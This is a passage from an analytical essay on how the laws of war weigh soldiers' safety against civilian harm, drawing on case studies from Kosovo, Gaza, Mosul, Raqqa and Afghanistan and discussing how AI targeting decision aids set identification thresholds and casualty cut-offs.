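The last of these applies directly to software that ranks targets. The second means that passing the proportionality test isn't enough. If six civilian deaths would not be excessive, but another weapon would feasibly do the same job and kill two, the officer has to use it.

### States that never joined

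By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol, according to the reference entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan had signed but not ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey were not parties either. The treaty itself therefore does not bind the United States or Israel, whose armies are among the best known for using decision aids.

States that haven't joined Protocol I are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as law. The ICRC holds that the treaty's rules on how to fight also exist in custom, where they apply to wars against armed groups as well. But not every provision of the treaty is necessarily custom. Pocar, in *To What Extent is Protocol I Customary International Law?*, starts from the principle that a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it, so a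 lawyer has to check whether each provision is custom when the question comes up. Luban thinks the proportionality rule has become custom, and Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks the duty to verify targets probably has too. It is less certain that custom includes the presumption in cases of doubt, because the United States denied for years that it did.

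### What "feasible" leaves open

Nearly every duty in Article 57 that could get a soldier killed depends on how the word "feasible" is interpreted. During the negotiations, some delegations took it to mean whatever was practically possible in all the circumstances, including those "relevant to the success of military operations". The ICRC's commentary rejects that last phrase as too broad, because an army that could appeal to success in general might neglect the duties altogether.

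Luban argues that "feasible" precautions can't include everything technically possible, no matter how many soldiers would be lost. He also argues that a precaution can be feasible even if it slightly raises the risk to soldiers, since the duty would otherwise require almost nothing. He finds no guidance between these extremes, presumably because the governments never agreed on any.

Under Wolf's test, a precaution is "feasible" when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, such as delay, use of resources and danger to the state's own troops. A state may consider these drawbacks when deciding which precautions to take, but they cannot excuse a deliberate attack on civilians. Wolf adds that the benefit and the drawbacks need not be proportionate in the Article 51 sense, though someone still has to decide which is greater.

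The test can help even without an agreed scale. On the made-up odds for Frank Richards's cellars, with Germans in one cellar in ten, throwing a grenade without shouting had a ratio of 18 to 1. An army could call the shout infeasible on grounds of safety only if it weighed a soldier's injury more than eighteen times as heavily as a civilian's. That would be hard to defend as a reading of "all feasible precautions". If nine cellars in ten held Germans, the ratio would be 0.22 to 1, and reasonable lawyers could disagree.

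What is feasible can also change during a battle. Flanagan (2022) examines whether the American-led coalition in west Mosul and Raqqa broke its duty by failing to adapt its targets and tactics once Islamic State was using civilians as shields. She accepts that the standard is flexible, but a flexible standard can become stricter as well as looser when an army learns more about who is in the buildings.

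### Two doors for the soldier's risk

Danger to soldiers can therefore be argued to limit the precautions the law requires. It can also count in the proportionality assessment, if keeping soldiers alive is part of the military advantage. Both arguments support an officer who wants to fire from a distance, but they work differently.

An officer may have to choose between shelling a house and searching it. If he uses the first argument, he says that the search is too dangerous to be feasible. He must still show that the shelling is proportionate by comparing the civilian deaths with the value of destroying whatever is in the house. If he uses the second argument, he counts the soldiers he has spared as part of that value. If he uses both, he relies on the danger of the search to rule out searching and also to help justify the deaths, so a more dangerous search makes both tests easier to pass.

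The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how the law applies to cyber operations, records a split over whether the safety of an attacker's own forces counts as military advantage. Most of the experts said it does not and treated it as a question of feasibility, while a minority disagreed. The majority's view would be easier to build into software, because an engineer could enter soldiers' risk once, when the tool compares methods, and leave it out when the tool weighs civilian harm against military advantage.

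The minority view is partly right. If a machine gun has pinned down a platoon, the reason for destroying it is to stop it killing soldiers, and that clearly counts as part of the advantage. One way to reconcile the two views is to count the danger that the target itself poses, but not the danger that the officer avoids by shelling instead of searching. Governments haven't made this distinction clearly. When Australia ratified the protocol in 1991, it declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces.

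### What governments tell their commanders

Under the 2015 edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, a precaution was not feasible, and so not required, if a commander found that it would endanger the mission or bring "an increased risk of harm to their own forces". A contributor to Just Security objected that this seemed to permit killing civilians whenever avoiding it carried any military disadvantage. That position is almost word for word the second of Luban's two extremes. A December 2016 revision still lets a commander reject a precaution because it endangers his troops, but it also lists the benefit to civilians among the factors he is to consider.

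Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016) welcomed the revision's much longer section on precautions, which includes some that American forces often take without believing the law requires them. A government can drop such precautions without changing its view of the law. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (March 2026) reported that Pete Hegseth had abolished the "civilian environment teams", which were meant to limit harm to civilians, and replaced the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force.

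The 2023 revision changed how the manual treats doubt about whether a person or object is a military objective. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the manual had previously denied that customary law contained any legal presumption of civilian status. Since July 2023, American forces have had a duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both civilians and soldiers. One reason, given in the old manual and quoted in another Lieber Institute commentary, is that fighters may hide among civilians to exploit the presumption. That could well happen, but fighters can exploit any rule that protects civilians, including the ban on attacking them, so the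 argument needs evidence that the presumption makes the problem much worse.

The US Department of Defense also affirmed that commanders may still decide "at the speed of relevance" based on a good-faith assessment of the information they have. So the presumption is a starting point, and an indication of hostility from software can displace it within seconds. Whether the indication should do so depends on how reliable it is.

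When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. The British military manual of 2004 also lists the risks to a commander's own troops among the factors he should consider when choosing how to attack. The manual assigns those risks no particular weight, so it leaves him freer than the American text of 2015 did to decide that his soldiers should take the risk.

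Israeli legal sources consider the risk to soldiers both when asking whether a less harmful option is required and when weighing military advantage against civilian harm. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killing, Israel's Supreme Court held that the army should arrest a civilian who takes part in fighting, if it can, instead of killing him, but need not try when the risk to soldiers' lives is too great. The court also contrasted shooting a sniper on his porch, which may be proportionate even if a neighbour is hurt, with bombing the building and harming scores of residents. In 2009 the foreign ministry's legal paper on the Gaza operation counted the security of a commander's own forces as part of military advantage, but called it a relevant consideration, not an overriding one. Both positions differ considerably from Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, which simply puts soldiers before foreign civilians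 outside the state's control.

The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, is looser than the protocol. It makes an attack a crime only if the attacker knows the harm will be "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Luban reads "clearly" as letting some excessive harm go unpunished, and "overall" as letting a defendant point to the value of the whole plan instead of the single attack. The drafters apparently wanted to be fair to people on trial, and Luban thinks it is a fallacy to treat this leeway as a standard of right conduct. A developer who used the statute as the specification for a decision aid would be designing it to avoid prison sentences, which requires less than obeying the law.

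### One civilian for one soldier?

Luban argues that the proportionality rule implies a limit that the treaty doesn't spell out. If an army's only gain from choosing one tactic over another is saving $x$ soldiers' lives, it must not cause more than $x$ additional civilian deaths. This makes the legal maximum for his risk transfer ratio 1. He thinks the duties of constant care, feasible precautions and warning suggest a lower maximum, though they don't strictly require it. An army that can't stay within the limit must protect its soldiers by avoiding the operation.

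Luban's reading of Article 51 is attractive, but it goes beyond the text in two ways. "Excessive" doesn't ordinarily mean "more than equal", and a court might find eleven civilian deaths to save ten soldiers regrettable but not excessive. The test in Article 51 is also based on an attack's total civilian harm and total advantage, whereas Luban compares one tactic with another. An air strike that kills ten civilians and destroys a large rocket store might pass this test even though a search would have saved four of the civilians and two soldiers would have died. Luban's limit would forbid the strike unless it had some other advantage over the search, such as a better chance of success.

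In *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality*, the law professor Robert Sloane rejects formulas for proportionality in general, though he doesn't address Luban's argument. The rule requires commanders to weigh civilian losses against military advantage, and he thinks the two have no common measure. This objection is strong when the advantage is a bridge but much weaker when it consists of soldiers' lives, because lives are then being compared with lives. Luban proposes his limit only for that case. In *Valor's Vices* (2012), Peter Margulies disputes the more basic claim that states have any duty to risk their forces.

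### Treating enemy civilians as one's own

Sloane mainly criticizes another attempt to define "excessive", which he calls the "as-if" thesis. Under this rule, which Margalit and Walzer drew from their kibbutz cases, a commander should take the same care among enemy civilians as among his own state's.

Sloane objects first that the standard varies with the conscience of whoever applies it. North Korea's government would probably sacrifice great numbers of its own people for a military aim, but this can't entitle it to kill as many South Koreans. Like Thomas Hurka, he also thinks a state may give its own citizens somewhat more weight. Finally, he argues that no army has ever met the standard. If the civilians at risk in NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia had been American and western European, NATO would almost certainly have looked for another way to fight. Yet the committee that reviewed the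 campaign for the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal found no clear breach of proportionality.

The North Korean example shows that a commander's feelings about his own citizens can't set the legal limit by themselves, but it doesn't show that the limit may differ for foreigners. One can hold that some levels of harm are excessive whoever suffers them, and still use the as-if question to catch a commander who applies two standards. Sloane gives the question a similar role, as a "reality check". His appeal to what armies do carries more weight in law than in ethics, because customary law develops partly from what states do. But armies rarely say openly that they count foreign civilians for less, and a practice that states don't defend as lawful is poor evidence of a legal right.

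His last doubt is about how often soldiers would have to take risks to protect civilians, which raises the problem of cumulative danger again, this time over a whole war. In a war between states, he finds it fairly uncontroversial that soldiers taking fire from a roof should get close enough to see who is inside before calling for artillery. But if an armed group fights from roofs as a strategy, soldiers following the same advice would take that risk every day, and he leaves open whether the law can reasonably require that of them.

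### Does the answer depend on rank?

*Proportionality in Military Force at War's Multiple Levels* (Bohrer and Osiel, 2013) argues that the philosophers have been answering different questions. It describes one war at three levels of command. A government that keeps losing soldiers on border patrol to ambushes and roadside bombs must decide whether to launch a large campaign, which will probably kill more civilians than the number of soldiers it has lost. A division commander has orders to take a town and can use aircraft or send soldiers house to house. A company knows that the enemy is holding one of its soldiers in a house with an elderly couple, who will probably die in the crossfire if the company attempts a rescue.

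Bohrer and Osiel argue that force protection plays a different role in each decision. The government's choice comes under the law on resorting to war, which has its own proportionality rule, and the other two decisions come under the law on conducting war. Bohrer and Osiel believe Kasher and Yadlin, Margalit and Walzer, and Luban each describe the law correctly, or at least better than their rivals do, for exactly one of the three decisions.

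The distinction between the two bodies of law is sound and useful. A government may go to war because its soldiers are dying on the border, but this doesn't permit a platoon in that war to cause more civilian deaths at each house. The distinction could easily be lost in software, for instance if a ministry's campaign goal of "minimise own losses" were copied unchanged into a tool that ranks weapons for a company. It is harder to see why the answer should change between the division and the company. Their officers differ in how much they know and how long they have to think, which affects what is feasible, but the elderly couple has the same claim not to be killed whichever officer gives the order.

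At every level, proportionality alone still doesn't settle the choice between McMahan's two attacks. One kills two civilians, and in the other, four of the attacker's soldiers die. Necessity, the requirement to cause no more harm than the aim needs, doesn't settle it either. Each attack avoids a harm that the other causes, so neither harm is simply needless, and counting deaths would favour the attack that kills the civilians. The choice depends on who should bear the harm. The treaty comes closest to answering that with its duty to choose the method that minimises civilian harm, but that duty is again limited to what is "feasible".

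### Verifying a target with software

Dorsey and Bo (2025) apply these duties to decision aids in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*. Drawing on reports about Israel's operations since October 2023, they argue that these tools now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can narrow the human role in legally important decisions. They therefore reject the common assumption that the tools merely assist.

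Wolf asks what armies can do about this besides telling the operator to be careful. He divides the process into stages and argues that the duty to verify covers all of them, because careful work at one stage could otherwise be undone at another. For example, an army might gather excellent evidence that a factory makes weapons, but then bomb a similar factory next to it because its pilots were sent too high, for their own safety, to tell the two apart.

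| Stage | How a civilian can become a target | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which groups are lawful targets | Lawyers wrongly include a group of civilians | Legal review, much as without software |
| Choosing the method | The army picks software that makes more mistakes than people would | Compare the error rates of both |
| Choosing the features | Civilians share the habits that the software looks for | Test the features, or require a closer match |
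| Classifying a person | The software malfunctions, or the operator trusts it too much | Give the operator time, training and new information |
| Identifying and locating him | Somebody else has his phone | Confirm his identity in another way |

Features matter most when fighters wear no uniform. Software then has to rely on what Wolf calls proxy features, which don't make anyone a lawful target but are correlated with being one. His example is Lavender as the Israeli magazine +972 described it, though he notes that the facts are disputed. Frequently changing phones doesn't make a man a fighter, but many weak signs together may give a high probability that he is one. Armies then have to decide how high a probability is enough.

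In Wolf's example, people who show every sign are fighters 99% of the time, but only half of all fighters show every sign. Accepting a 90% match would find more fighters but also mark more civilians. Fighters the software misses may later shoot at soldiers, so the choice of how strict a match to require trades risk to soldiers against risk to civilians. Wolf would have commanders make that choice by asking whether a stricter match is feasible.

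The first precaution he proposes is measuring how often the software is wrong, because without that figure nobody can judge whether any other precaution is worthwhile. If 20% of the people marked are civilians, an improvement that halves the errors spares 100 civilians per thousand people marked, but if 1% are civilians, it spares only five. A delay that would clearly be worth accepting to spare 100 civilians might not be worth accepting to spare five.

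It's essential to know which error rate the developer has measured. Wolf's error rate in these examples is the share of marked people who are civilians. Engineers usually use "false positive rate" to mean the share of civilians who are marked, and the two rates can differ greatly. In a town of 98,000 civilians and 2,000 fighters, software that marks 1% of the civilians and half of the fighters would mark 980 civilians and 1,000 fighters. Its false positive rate would be 1%, but almost half of the people it marks would be civilians.

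An operator can catch some of these mistakes by looking at the data the software used and judging whether the result seems right, if he has the time and training and can understand the system. He can also check something the software has not considered. According to +972, Lavender's operators checked only that the target was male. That would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. Wolf doesn't assume that people are better at this than machines, and his reasoning would favour using software if it made fewer mistakes and wasn't too burdensome to use.

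Unlike Richards's shout, most of these precautions are taken before anyone is near the house. Testing the features, measuring the errors and training the operators take time and money, and the delay may leave soldiers without a tool that would have protected them. But an army that skips these steps can seldom say, as Richards could have said at the cellar door, that the precaution might have got a man shot.

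## What happened when armies shifted risk?

Luban's risk transfer ratio compares two tactics, but casualty records cover only the tactic the army used. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia from high altitude in 1999, it killed about 500 civilians and lost nobody in combat. Calculating the ratio also requires the numbers of civilians and aircrew who would have died if the planes had flown lower, which nobody could observe. The known casualties are consistent with very different ratios. If flying lower would have spared 100 civilians and killed five aircrew, the ratio for flying high would be 20. If it would have spared ten civilians and killed twenty aircrew, the ratio would be one-half.

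A lopsided death count doesn't prove that an army moved risk onto civilians, because the army may have been much stronger than its enemy, or the enemy may have fought from people's homes. Of the four wars discussed here, only Afghanistan has before-and-after figures for both soldiers and civilians, and those figures measure the trade only roughly at best. In Kosovo and Raqqa, there is good evidence that commanders protected their own forces in ways that endangered civilians, but not of how many civilians died as a result. The evidence for Gaza in 2008–2009 is weaker.

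### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. In *Kosovo After-Action Review* (1999), Cohen, the US defence secretary, and Shelton, the country's most senior officer, told the Senate that Serbian air defences had proved hard to destroy, so commanders chose to keep aircraft above the reach of most of them. For part of the campaign, the minimum altitude was 15,000 feet.

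NATO could have flown its planes lower. It could also have used the Apache attack helicopters that the US Army sent to Albania, but commanders decided that the benefits of flying them at low altitude no longer justified the risk. Another option was to invade. Bohrer and Osiel think a land operation would probably have caused less incidental harm to civilians, but they are judging an invasion that never happened, and ground fighting in Kosovo's towns could also have killed many people.

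The civilian death toll is fairly well established. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, put it at about 500. Human Rights Watch (2000) had counted between 488 and 527, and a publication by the Yugoslav foreign ministry, which had an incentive to overstate the toll, documented about 495. Luban, however, gives a figure of more than a thousand.

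The clearest case against flying high is the attack near Djakovica on 14 April. Pilots at about 15,000 feet saw villages burning one after another and mistook a line of dark green vehicles for the forces setting the fires. Over the next hour and a half, several aircraft bombed two convoys that included refugees on tractors, killing about 70 to 75 people. Amnesty International's *NATO/FRY* (2000) quotes General Michael Short, who commanded the air forces, as saying that his crews afterwards wanted spotter planes to go down to 5,000 feet and strike planes to 8,000. They told him that "none of us want to hit a tractor full of refugees again", and they accepted that flying lower was significantly more dangerous.

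NATO then required crews to confirm by sight that no civilians were in the target area, and some planes later flew as low as 6,000 feet. This change is the closest we have to a comparison of the two tactics in Kosovo. NATO still had no combat deaths, which suggests that the original limit may have been stricter than the crews' safety required. But only some planes flew low, and only after weeks of attacks on the air defences. A few weeks could also pass without a death even if the risk was real. The benefit to civilians is also hard to measure, because NATO still killed some of them after the change.

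Altitude can't explain all the deaths. At Grdelica, a guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge hit a passenger train, killing at least ten people. According to NATO's commander, the pilot was miles away, concentrating on his aim point on a five-inch screen, and noticed the train less than a second before impact. A German critic calculated that the pilot had more time, though the committee thought it was still under seven or eight seconds. At Koshare, NATO bombed a barracks that the Kosovo Liberation Army, which was fighting the same enemy, had captured weeks earlier. The rebels reported seven dead. Flying lower might not have saved anyone in either case. Human Rights Watch asked whether flying high had contributed to deaths in attacks on convoys and other moving targets, and concluded there wasn't enough evidence to say.

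NATO's policy on warnings is a plainer example of risk transfer. NATO officials told Amnesty International that they generally gave no warnings, for fear of endangering aircrews. When NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television at 2.20 in the morning, between 10 and 17 people died. A specific warning could have emptied the building, but it would also have alerted the air defences. The facts are unclear, though, because foreign journalists had apparently heard that an attack was coming and Yugoslav officials may have expected it. Amnesty also points out that aircrew safety can't explain why NATO gave no warnings before cruise missile attacks, since the missiles have no crew.

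Cohen and Shelton defended the campaign as the "most precise and lowest-collateral-damage air campaign in history". They also said its paramount lesson was that "the well-being of our people must remain our first priority". The claim about precision could be true even if NATO could have spared more civilians by taking more risk. NATO officials told Amnesty that flying high hadn't raised the civilian toll, because crews called off attacks when they couldn't identify the target. But the officials also admitted that a crew at 15,000 feet couldn't tell whether civilians had moved close to the target, which means the crew couldn't have called off an attack to spare them.

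The ICTY committee found nothing inherently unlawful in flying above the air defences and thought NATO had distinguished military targets from civilians in the vast majority of cases. It said the crews at Djakovica could have benefited from an early look at lower altitude, but that neither they nor their commanders had been reckless enough to face criminal charges. But the committee was only deciding whether to recommend a criminal investigation, and it said the law leaves unresolved how far a commander must expose his own forces to spare civilians.

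A.P.V. Rogers, a former head of the British Army's legal services whom Amnesty quotes, said a crew should not attack if a close look at the target is too dangerous for them, attacking without one would put civilians in real danger, and no friendly forces are in immediate danger. Many crews over Kosovo could have followed this rule at no risk to themselves. But it would have left more Serbian units free to burn villages, so some of the risk would have fallen on the Albanians NATO had come to help.

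### Gaza, 2008–2009

Israel's operation began on 27 December 2008 with air strikes, continued with a ground invasion by thousands of soldiers, and lasted 22 days. Ten Israeli soldiers died, including four who, according to McMahan, were killed by their own side's fire. The Israeli human rights group B'Tselem counted 1,387 Palestinians killed, of whom 773 had taken no part in the fighting. The Israeli army counted 1,166 killed, of whom it classified 295 as uninvolved and could not classify another 162, all men.

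McMahan estimates that Israel killed more than a hundred civilians for every soldier whom Palestinian fighters killed. The ratio is about 129 to one using B'Tselem's count and about 49 to one using the Israeli army's. These ratios don't compare the results of different tactics. An army with armour and air support would probably lose far fewer people than its opponent even if it took every precaution that Walzer asks for.

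The alternative would have been to get close to more buildings before firing on them. McMahan thinks some Israeli forces tried to minimise their own risk even where this foreseeably increased the harm to civilians, and he calls this a departure from constraints the army had previously accepted. If he is right, those forces transferred risk from themselves to civilians. The casualty totals aren't enough to estimate how much, because they don't record how often soldiers shelled a building they could have approached, who was inside, or what threats the soldiers would have faced on the way.

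Kasher defended the operation partly by arguing that deaths are a poor measure of danger. A rocket from Gaza hit a classroom in the Israeli city of Ashkelon on a Saturday, when it was empty. He wrote that dozens of children would have died on a school day, and that their luck doesn't make the attack less threatening. He is right, and his point applies to soldiers too, since an army can lose ten people in an operation that could easily have killed a hundred. But it also applies to the Palestinians whom Israeli shells narrowly missed. Kasher concluded that Palestinians threatened Israelis more than Israel threatened the residents who lived near fighters. Three Israeli civilians died during the operation, so that conclusion would need very strong evidence about near misses.

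Kasher's other defence was that proportionality compares the protection a campaign brings with the harm it does, and doesn't require equal numbers of dead. That may justify going to war, but it doesn't help a commander decide whether to shell a particular house or approach it. Kasher also complained that critics were judging the operation without a full and reliable account of the facts, but without that account it is also hard to defend how the army divided the risk between soldiers and civilians.

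### Mosul and Raqqa, 2017

Against Islamic State, the United States found another way to keep its own soldiers out of danger. Iraqi and Syrian partners did most of the ground fighting while an American-led coalition supplied air power. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, describes this strategy as "limited liability, limited risk". Much of the danger passed to the partner forces. In its budget request for 2018, the Pentagon reported that Iraq's elite counter-terrorism force had suffered 40% losses in the battle for Mosul.

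Civilians are not necessarily safer when soldiers take more risk. In Mosul, Iraqi soldiers fought street by street and suffered heavy casualties, but they also called for air strikes and artillery as they advanced. The Associated Press estimated in December 2017 that between 9,000 and 11,000 civilians had died in the battle. Islamic State killed many of them, but the AP attributed at least 3,200 deaths to Iraqi or coalition fire, while the coalition acknowledged 326.

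In Raqqa, the partners were the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces, who took the city between June and October. The coalition estimated that it had killed 178 civilians there, according to *Military's Bloody Battle for Raqqa Seen as ‘Cautionary Tale’* (2022). PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) put the number at 1,600 or more. RAND's summary of its Raqqa research, *Civilian Casualties*, reports that outside investigators had identified 744 people whose deaths they attributed to American strikes. RAND also estimated that the battle destroyed 60–80% of the city, according to CBS News' *Battle for Raqqa offers "cautionary tale" on harm to civilians*.

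The Pentagon commissioned the RAND study, which appeared in 2022. The researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots and aid workers, and read strike logs and casualty assessments. They concluded that American forces had faced a "considerable risk trade-off" (quoted by ABC17 News) in relying on air power with few troops on the ground. More ground troops could have improved the coalition's ability to prevent civilian harm and respond to it, partly through contact with residents. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and allies didn’t do enough to lessen civilian casualties*, the study found that relying on air power lowered the risk to American troops and raised it for civilians.

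This is the best evidence of risk transfer from the three cases where an army protected its own soldiers, because the researchers could talk to the people who made the choice. It still shows only which way the risk shifted, not by how much. Nobody knows how many Americans would have died in a larger ground force, or how many residents that force would have saved. Strike logs record what an army did, but if planners also kept their estimates for the options they rejected, a later reviewer would have at least rough estimates of both numbers. A planning tool could store these with little extra work.

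The coalition also chose to surround the city. RAND thought this probably made it harder to open escape routes for civilians and may have pushed Islamic State further into the crowded centre. According to Al-Monitor's *Pentagon could have done more to prevent casualties in key Syria battle* (2022), driving the fighters out would have lowered the danger to civilians but let fighters escape, and might have lengthened the campaign. Surrounding the city thus put civilians at risk more for the sake of the mission than to protect American soldiers. Airwars recounts that local leaders and the Syrian Democratic Forces eventually made a deal in which several hundred fighters surrendered in exchange for the release of thousands of trapped people. The deal doesn't prove that an earlier one was possible, because fighters close to defeat may have accepted terms they would have refused in June.

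Airwars adds that reported civilian deaths across Iraq and Syria rose sixfold in the month after the US defence secretary presented a plan to surround Islamic State and let no foreign fighters escape. The timing suggests the plan may have contributed, but the assault on the crowded western half of Mosul had begun only days before the plan was presented, and would probably have increased reported deaths under the old plan too.

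RAND criticized the coalition for having "focused intently on the civilian casualty risk for each strike" while largely ignoring the long-term effects of its actions on people's livelihoods. A decision aid that clears strikes one at a time could lead to the same mistake, because the estimated civilian casualties from each strike might be acceptable even if the strikes together left most of a city uninhabitable.

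Lolita Baldor reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, John Kirby, replied, "No other military works as hard as we do to mitigate civilian harm." Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) reports that RAND agreed the department had followed policies stricter than the law of war and did not accuse it of breaking that law. Like NATO's boast about precision, Kirby's reply defends the care taken in the strikes but doesn't explain why a larger ground force would have been too dangerous.

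### Afghanistan, 2009

In Afghanistan, by contrast, a change in tactics shifted risk from civilians to soldiers. Foreign troops there had relied heavily on close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly soldiers. In July 2009 the new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, ordered leaders to limit such strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. He acknowledged that this restraint carried risks for his troops, but argued that turning the population against them would be more dangerous in the long run.

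The UN mission in Afghanistan counted 828 civilians killed by foreign and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. The website iCasualties recorded 155 American military deaths in 2008 and 499 in 2010. Between 2008 and 2010, annual civilian deaths caused by these forces fell by 388 and American deaths rose by 344, or about 1.1 fewer civilian deaths for each additional American death. These figures alone don't show that shifting risk to soldiers caused either change.

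That number is almost certainly wrong. The American force roughly tripled over those two years, and so did its deaths, so the average soldier's risk may hardly have changed. Roadside bombs caused more than half of the coalition's combat deaths, and air strikes could not have prevented most of those. The estimate of civilians spared is too low, since a force three times as large would probably have killed more civilians had the rules stayed the same. Correcting either error raises the number of civilians spared for each soldier lost, but nobody can say by how much.

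Bohrer and Osiel attribute the rise in military casualties to the new policy, and add that the losses created pressure at home to withdraw. The policy they mean combined limits on air strikes with a call for soldiers to spend their days among the population. Soldiers on foot in a village are exposed to roadside bombs whatever the rules on air strikes are, so an army that adopted the limits without the patrols might have quite different losses.

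Many troops believed that the rules were endangering them, and Bohrer and Osiel cite press reports from 2010 and 2012 in which soldiers complained. McMahan quotes a defence analyst who argued in February 2010 that the limits on air strikes had "swung too far" towards sparing innocent people. A soldier who has just been refused air support knows things about his own danger that annual totals don't show, but he is less able to know whether the strike would have killed a family, or whether their relatives would have attacked the next patrol.

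A rule's wording can also be a poor guide to what troops do. When General David Petraeus took over in mid-2010, the press reported that he had tightened the restrictions further. But according to a report that Bohrer and Osiel cite, coalition aircraft were by then flying 50% more attack missions than in the same period of 2009, and civilian casualties were rising. The UN's total for all of 2010 was still lower than in 2009.

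McChrystal's claim that restraint would protect soldiers is easier to test than the effect of his directive. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Condra, Felter, Iyengar and Shapiro compared Afghan districts with similar histories of violence. After a typical incident in which foreign forces harmed civilians, an average-sized district had about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. They found no similar effect in Iraq. Felter and Shapiro later argued in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy* (2017) that sparing civilians could help an army win.

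Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one attack in fifty kills a soldier. Avoiding a typical incident, and the six extra attacks that follow it, would then save 0.12 of a soldier's life on average. If calling off a strike raises a platoon's expected deaths by less than that, restraint is safer for soldiers as well as civilians. If it raises them by more, soldiers as a whole face more risk, though the increase is smaller than the platoon itself would think. The platoon that holds fire may not be the one spared the attacks, which partly explains the complaints. On the same study's evidence, restraint in Iraq would not have saved soldiers' lives in this way.

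### When distance helps

Luban's scenario assumes that soldiers who fight close to the enemy can more easily tell who is a civilian. In Afghanistan, fighting close often led to less careful targeting, because soldiers who were pinned down called for bombs in a hurry. Human Rights Watch's 2008 report *Troops in Contact* found that planned air strikes on suspected Taliban targets rarely killed civilians. Almost all the civilian deaths from air strikes came from rapid strikes, often in support of ground troops. The coalition also carried out hurried strikes in Raqqa to defend its Syrian partners, according to CBS News. A planner comparing an air strike with a ground assault should therefore account for the air strikes that the assault is likely to need.

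The pilots who attacked the convoy at Djakovica had looked at the vehicles with their own eyes and thought they were military. NATO later said the vehicles looked like tractors on the cockpit video. The ICTY committee noted that in most of the attacking planes, one person had to both fly and identify the target. A second person watching the video from somewhere safe, or software that could recognise a tractor, might have stopped the attack without pilots having to fly lower.

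Drones already offered some of this in 1999. NATO lost 15 of them over Yugoslavia, and Cohen and Shelton valued them because they could stay above hostile territory and gather information without risking a crew. In a case like the convoy, where the refugees were out in the open, having time to watch probably matters more than being close.

Overhead surveillance helps less when people are indoors. Amnesty International's *War of Annihilation* describes how residents of Raqqa were caught between coalition strikes and escape routes that Islamic State had mined. Rasha Badran, who survived an air strike there, asked, "Didn't the surveillance planes see that we were civilian families?" An overhead camera can show very little of a family sheltering inside from shelling, so a screen that shows no civilians at a house is poor evidence that the house is empty.

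## How do targeting systems in use already settle the choice?

NATO's altitude limit over Kosovo was a single rule that visibly traded risk to aircrews against risk to civilians. Current targeting procedures make the same trade-off through several settings: how sure a force must be of a person's identity, how it estimates civilian deaths, how many it will accept, who must approve a strike, and what changes when its own soldiers are under fire. Armies had all of these before AI, but software applies them to far more targets and leaves less time to examine each one.

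### From a detection to an approval

An identification standard sets how sure a force must be that a target is what it appears to be. A strike threshold is such a standard written as a number.

A planner estimates casualties from the area a weapon can damage and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. Suppose a bomb can kill anyone within 40 metres, an area of about 5,000 square metres, and the neighbourhood has one person per 500 square metres at night. The estimate is ten deaths. If the planner assumes that half the residents have fled, the estimate falls to five, even if nobody has checked the houses.

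The results of these checks also depend on the software's data and settings. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a Palantir tool that searches a circle around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and homes. It always searches the no-strike list, a worldwide register of civilian sites, but the list can be out of date. The user chooses which other records to search, how wide the circle is and how often to repeat the check. A school 150 metres from the target may show up with one radius and not with another.

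Estimates of this kind usually count only civilians, so an air strike gets the same figure whether or not it would spare a platoon a dangerous search. A casualty cut-off limits civilian deaths according to the importance of the target, and it also doesn't account for the risk to the soldiers who would otherwise have to go in.

Approval levels restrict strikes mainly by delaying them. David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghan war, told the magazine that at first a four-star general had to approve every bomb. He said the restrictions made American forces pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asked how many people died as a result. That's a fair question, but nobody can answer it, just as nobody can say how many civilians NATO would have saved by flying lower. In 2015, planners told Deptula that approval for a target in Syria could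 take more than 45 days. Few mobile targets stay in place that long, so slow approval can prevent strikes that the rules allow.

Targeting rules account for soldiers' safety mostly through the exception for self-defence. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an American pilot, was escorting an army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from four directions at the edge of a town. The exception allowed him to bomb the buildings the fire was coming from but gave no guidance on whether he should. He and his wingman held back because the bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings and the shooting didn't seem to be hurting anyone. A gunship with more suitable weapons destroyed the firing positions 15 minutes later. The convoy spent longer in danger for the sake of the townspeople only because the two pilots chose restraint.

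This makes the relative weight given to soldiers' and civilians' lives depend, oddly, on whether troops are under fire. A cut-off of zero rules out any planned strike that is expected to kill even one civilian, however many soldiers it would spare. Once troops report that they are under fire, the cut-off no longer applies, and only proportionality and the commander's judgement limit civilian deaths. Some difference is justified, because soldiers under fire can't wait 45 days. But civilians in the next house have the same claim to be spared as they had before the shooting started.

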